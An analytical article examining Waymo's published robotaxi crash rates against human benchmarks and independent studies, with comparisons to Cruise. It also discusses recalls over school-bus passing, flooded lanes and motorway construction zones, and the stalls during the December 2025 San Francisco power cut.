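Waymo has since compared its crashes with those of human drivers several times, and all the figures here are the company's own. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 7.1 million driverless miles. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* reported the company's results at about 22 million miles. The later figures come from a public web page that Waymo updates every few months.

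| Driverless miles | Data up to | Injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | October 2023 | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% | Kusano and colleagues |
| about 22 million | 2024 | – | – | 73% | Highways News |
| 127.2 million | September 2025 | 0.74 | 3.97 | 81% | Waymo |
| 170.7 million | December 2025 | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% | Waymo |
| 220.6 million | March 2026 | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | Waymo |
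| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | Waymo |

The first rate comes from only about three crashes. If the true rate had been 0.74 all along, there would be a more than one-in-five chance of three or fewer crashes in 7.1 million miles, so the cars did not necessarily get worse after 2023. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites the same study but gives the reduction as 80 per cent instead of 85, a difference that one more crash would account for.

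The jump from 73 to 81 per cent is no better evidence that the cars improved, because Waymo changed its method in between. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), from January 2025 it counted injuries of unknown severity, which raised its own total. It also adjusted the human benchmark to match where its cars drive, which raised the human figure in busy districts.

Waymo bases its benchmark for human drivers on police records from the counties where it operates, counting the vehicles in injury crashes and leaving out motorways. It counts vehicles rather than collisions because its own figure is also per vehicle. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, each has had one crash in 100 miles, but a count of collisions would give one in 200. Waymo then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury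 crashes that federal researchers think go unreported to the police.

That last correction is a national estimate, and the true share may vary by city. Without it, the benchmark for June 2026 would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74 per cent, instead of 82.

Another objection is that a driverless taxi is sometimes empty, so there are fewer people in it to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag were also 82 per cent below the benchmark. This is a good answer, and whatever the exact percentage, Waymo's cars injure people much less often per mile than the average driver on similar streets.

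That comparison with people doesn't show whether the cars have improved. Each version of the web page gives totals since the service began, which hides recent changes. The table subtracts the September 2025 totals from the June 2026 totals to get figures for the latest nine months in the four cities that appear in both versions.

| City | Waymo, to September 2025 | Waymo, October 2025 to June 2026 | Human benchmark, to September 2025 | Human benchmark, October 2025 to June 2026 |
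|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.53 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| San Francisco | 0.88 | 0.48 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.84 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Austin | 0.63 | 0.48 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| All four | 0.74 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Waymo's rate of injury crashes per million miles fell by 18 per cent, from 94 crashes in 127 million miles to 82 in 136 million. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time.

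The human benchmark fell too, by 14 per cent, which suggests that the cars had moved to easier streets. This is clearest in San Francisco, where Waymo's crash rate nearly halved but the human benchmark also fell by about 29 per cent. The company now labels the area "San Francisco Bay Area", and the extra miles probably included quieter places outside the city. After allowing for the benchmark, a drop like San Francisco's would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Across the four cities, Waymo's advantage over human drivers rose from 81 to 82 per cent.

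These subtractions are approximate, because Waymo may revise old figures as well as add new ones. The human benchmark for Phoenix went down, up and down again over successive updates, which looks more like revision than a change in which streets the cars drove. But crashes with an airbag deployment show much the same pattern in the four cities, at 0.31 per million miles before October 2025 and 0.29 afterwards. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) wrote that its safety performance "remains strong", and it doesn't describe this pattern as improvement.

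The figures for serious injuries are more hopeful. Waymo's data imply three crashes with a serious injury or death in the first 127 million miles, and none in the next 144 million. But even if the rate had not changed, there would be about a one in ten chance of all three falling in the earlier period. Recent cases may also be missing, because Waymo doesn't count a crash in this category until it has the police report.

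Deaths are rarer still, so a fleet would have to drive 252 million miles without killing anyone to show that it was no deadlier than the average American driver. Waymo has driven farther than that, but it doesn't list deaths separately and says it has not yet driven far enough to test its death rate.

The cars could have improved while their crash rate stayed steady if they took on harder driving. The benchmark adjusts for location but not for time of day, and Waymo says it lacks the data on human driving to do that. Some software releases could also have made the cars worse even though the overall rate stayed steady. Waymo doesn't split its results by release because, it says, smaller samples weaken the statistics. This is a fair reason for injury crashes, since the fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026, enough to expect about 11 of them, and a release that halved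 that number would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Minor collisions are more common. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) grouped 648 of Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 by city, quarter and three versions of the software. Its estimate of 116 million miles gives a rate of 5.6 reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, a month's driving would produce about 95 crashes, enough for a 30 per cent fall from one month to the next to be noticeable.

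Mileage for each version is missing. The same study had to estimate even the mileage for each city, using each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven up to December 2025. This gives Austin 6.3 per cent of the miles and a rate of about 10 crashes per million miles. But Austin's service was growing, and it had nearly 11 per cent of the four cities' driving between October 2025 and June 2026. With that share its rate would be about 6, so the estimate could easily make the service look more dangerous than it was.

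### What outsiders found

The best outside check on Waymo is the study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which also counted Cruise's crashes. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

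| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher, on a small sample |

The institute's figure for San Francisco looks far worse than the 90 per cent reduction that Waymo reports there, partly because the institute counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, while Waymo counted only those with injuries. Waymo's cars seem to avoid serious crashes better than minor ones. Across all four cities, the institute found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own result, whereas Kusano and colleagues had found only 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. The institute and Waymo also used different human benchmarks and periods, so the rest of the gap is hard to explain.

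The institute judged the crashes itself but relied on Waymo for the mileage. Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Safety Research Partners". The insurer Swiss Re studied liability claims jointly with Waymo, so its results are only partly independent. Over 3.8 million miles, it found 76 per cent fewer property claims than for human drivers and no injury claims. Over 25 million miles, it found 88 per cent fewer property claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. The first study was too small to show whether the cars had got better at avoiding damage or worse at avoiding injury.

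By the institute's standard, Cruise had very roughly 9 crashes per million driverless miles, against 1.3 for Waymo. Some of this difference is due to location, since Waymo drove a lot in Phoenix. But Chen and Shladover found that even within San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed about a quarter as often as Cruise's.

No other American company has published the driverless mileage needed to calculate such a rate. The institute found ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but could not tell whether that was many or few. Tesla began its robotaxi service in 2025, after the study period. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the current system for collecting data was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

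Researchers who want to follow several fleets over time have had to work round this gap. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided the number of incidents in a public database by the monthly test mileage that companies reported to California from December 2020 to November 2024. The rate averaged 1.67 incidents per million miles and fell by 0.023 a month. That would be a large drop over four years, about 1.1, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

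A more serious problem than the p-value is that the incidents came from several states, while the miles were all driven in California. If companies moved driving to Texas and Arizona, the incident rate would appear to rise even if the cars hadn't changed. The database also includes near misses and odd behaviour that people happened to notice. The study suggests that more driving, rather than greater risk, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but such data can't establish it.

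*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among automated cars with the mix among human drivers, without using mileage. This can reveal a weakness in a particular manoeuvre for any company that files crash reports. It can't show whether a fleet is crashing less, because the mix would stay the same if every kind of crash became half as common.

### School buses

Waymo's recalls provide better evidence about particular faults. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and wait until the signals end. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past these buses after stopping or slowing down, while the signals were still on.

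The cause was a regression in a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users intended. The software already had a feature that kept the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after the release the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and move the car to clear a path. The feature and the change may each have made sense separately. Cruise's bus crash of March 2023 had a similar origin, in a new release that changed how the software handled buses.

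- 22 September 2025: Waymo's monitoring picked up the first case that the company later linked to the fault.
- October: its engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent, and found the cause. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a case in Georgia.
- 5 to 17 November: Waymo installed a correction in every affected car.
- 10 December: the company filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

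Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, it said its fixes were sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts. Its cars continued to pass school buses, and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

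This does not prove that the original fault came back. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody in it stopped correctly for a bus and sent remote staff a query about whether the bus had its signals on. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

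In that case the software did what the recall was meant to make it do, at least until a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. Waymo may therefore have repaired the software fault while its cars kept passing buses for another reason, which puts a child stepping off the bus in the same danger. A company also can't judge a repair just by replaying old failures against new software, since the replay would not include the remote worker's mistake.

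Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If that is right, it is fairly strong evidence that the problem became much less common. The 12 earlier citations came within about seven weeks. At that pace, Waymo would have received about 40 over the roughly 25 school weeks between March and early November, and its cars were driving more miles than before. But citations depend on cameras and police, and no public figure shows how many stopped buses the cars encountered, though NHTSA can ask Waymo for that number.

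### Floods, motorway works and a power cut

Waymo has done well in new places, which are one test of whether a system copes with new situations. In Atlanta, which Waymo added to its published results in 2026, its cars had about seven injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, 87 per cent fewer than the human benchmark. Much of what the software needed there clearly carried over from other cities. But Atlanta was a limited test, because Waymo could map the streets and test there before letting the cars drive alone, and most driving in Atlanta resembles driving in Phoenix.

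Two recalls in 2026 involved less familiar conditions. In May, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but fail to stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The software could detect the water but responded wrongly, much as Cruise's software had correctly tracked the woman and the Nissan on 2 October 2023 without slowing down. Waymo first tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

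The other recall concerned cars that could enter a closed construction zone on a motorway and continue at speed. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counted 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo's cars had driven around roadworks in cities since at least their first million driverless miles. That experience evidently did not prepare them well enough for motorway roadworks, where closures are longer and speeds are higher. This is the clearest case in Waymo's record of a skill failing to transfer, though NHTSA's summary doesn't give the technical cause.

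At the end of November 2026 there was still no final fix, and the cars were staying off motorways in the meantime. Cruise had also restricted left turns as an interim measure in 2022.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic until the company paused its service. Waymo said its software was designed to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but that cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm this, and a surge in requests delayed the replies. The cars had encountered dead traffic lights before, but the company had never received hundreds of these requests at once.

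The stoppage closely resembled Cruise's jam of June 2022, although that one began with a failed connection to a server. In both cases, cars that might have managed one at a time depended on a shared service that could not support them all. Waymo had by then driven well over 100 million more miles than Cruise, but ordinary driving doesn't test a whole fleet at once. Crash rates leave out most such stoppages, and the transport journalist Andrew J. Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

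### Why Waymo's record differs from Cruise's

Waymo's injury rate was already low in its first 7.1 million driverless miles, and the next 264 million did not clearly lower it. At a comparable stage, Cruise was crashing several times as often as Waymo. Most of the difference between the two fleets therefore existed before either had much driverless experience. These records don't support the conclusion that Waymo became safe by driving so much, or that Cruise would have done the same if it had kept going.

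Waymo's driverless mileage grew at least as fast as Cruise's in 2023, although Cruise's failure is often blamed on faster expansion. Between early 2023 and that October, Waymo went from one million driverless miles to 7.1 million, while Cruise went from one million to roughly 5 million. But Waymo had started four years earlier and had driven tens of millions of test miles over the previous decade. That testing, and the accompanying simulation and engineering, may have improved its cars more than driverless operation did. Sensors are a less likely explanation, because both companies combined lidar, radar and cameras.

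Money and permits affected how many miles each company drove. When Waymo passed 170 million miles, it was still seeking more than $15 billion from investors, whereas GM had stopped funding Cruise. Regulators and investors are more patient with a fleet that rarely hurts anyone, so Waymo has driven the most miles partly because its early safety record was good. A comparison between companies would therefore show safer fleets with more miles even if no fleet had improved with driving.

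Voluntary disclosure adds a similar bias, because a company with worse numbers than Waymo's would have less reason to publish them. Waymo chooses to publish its mileage, and anyone can download the list of crashes behind its rates.
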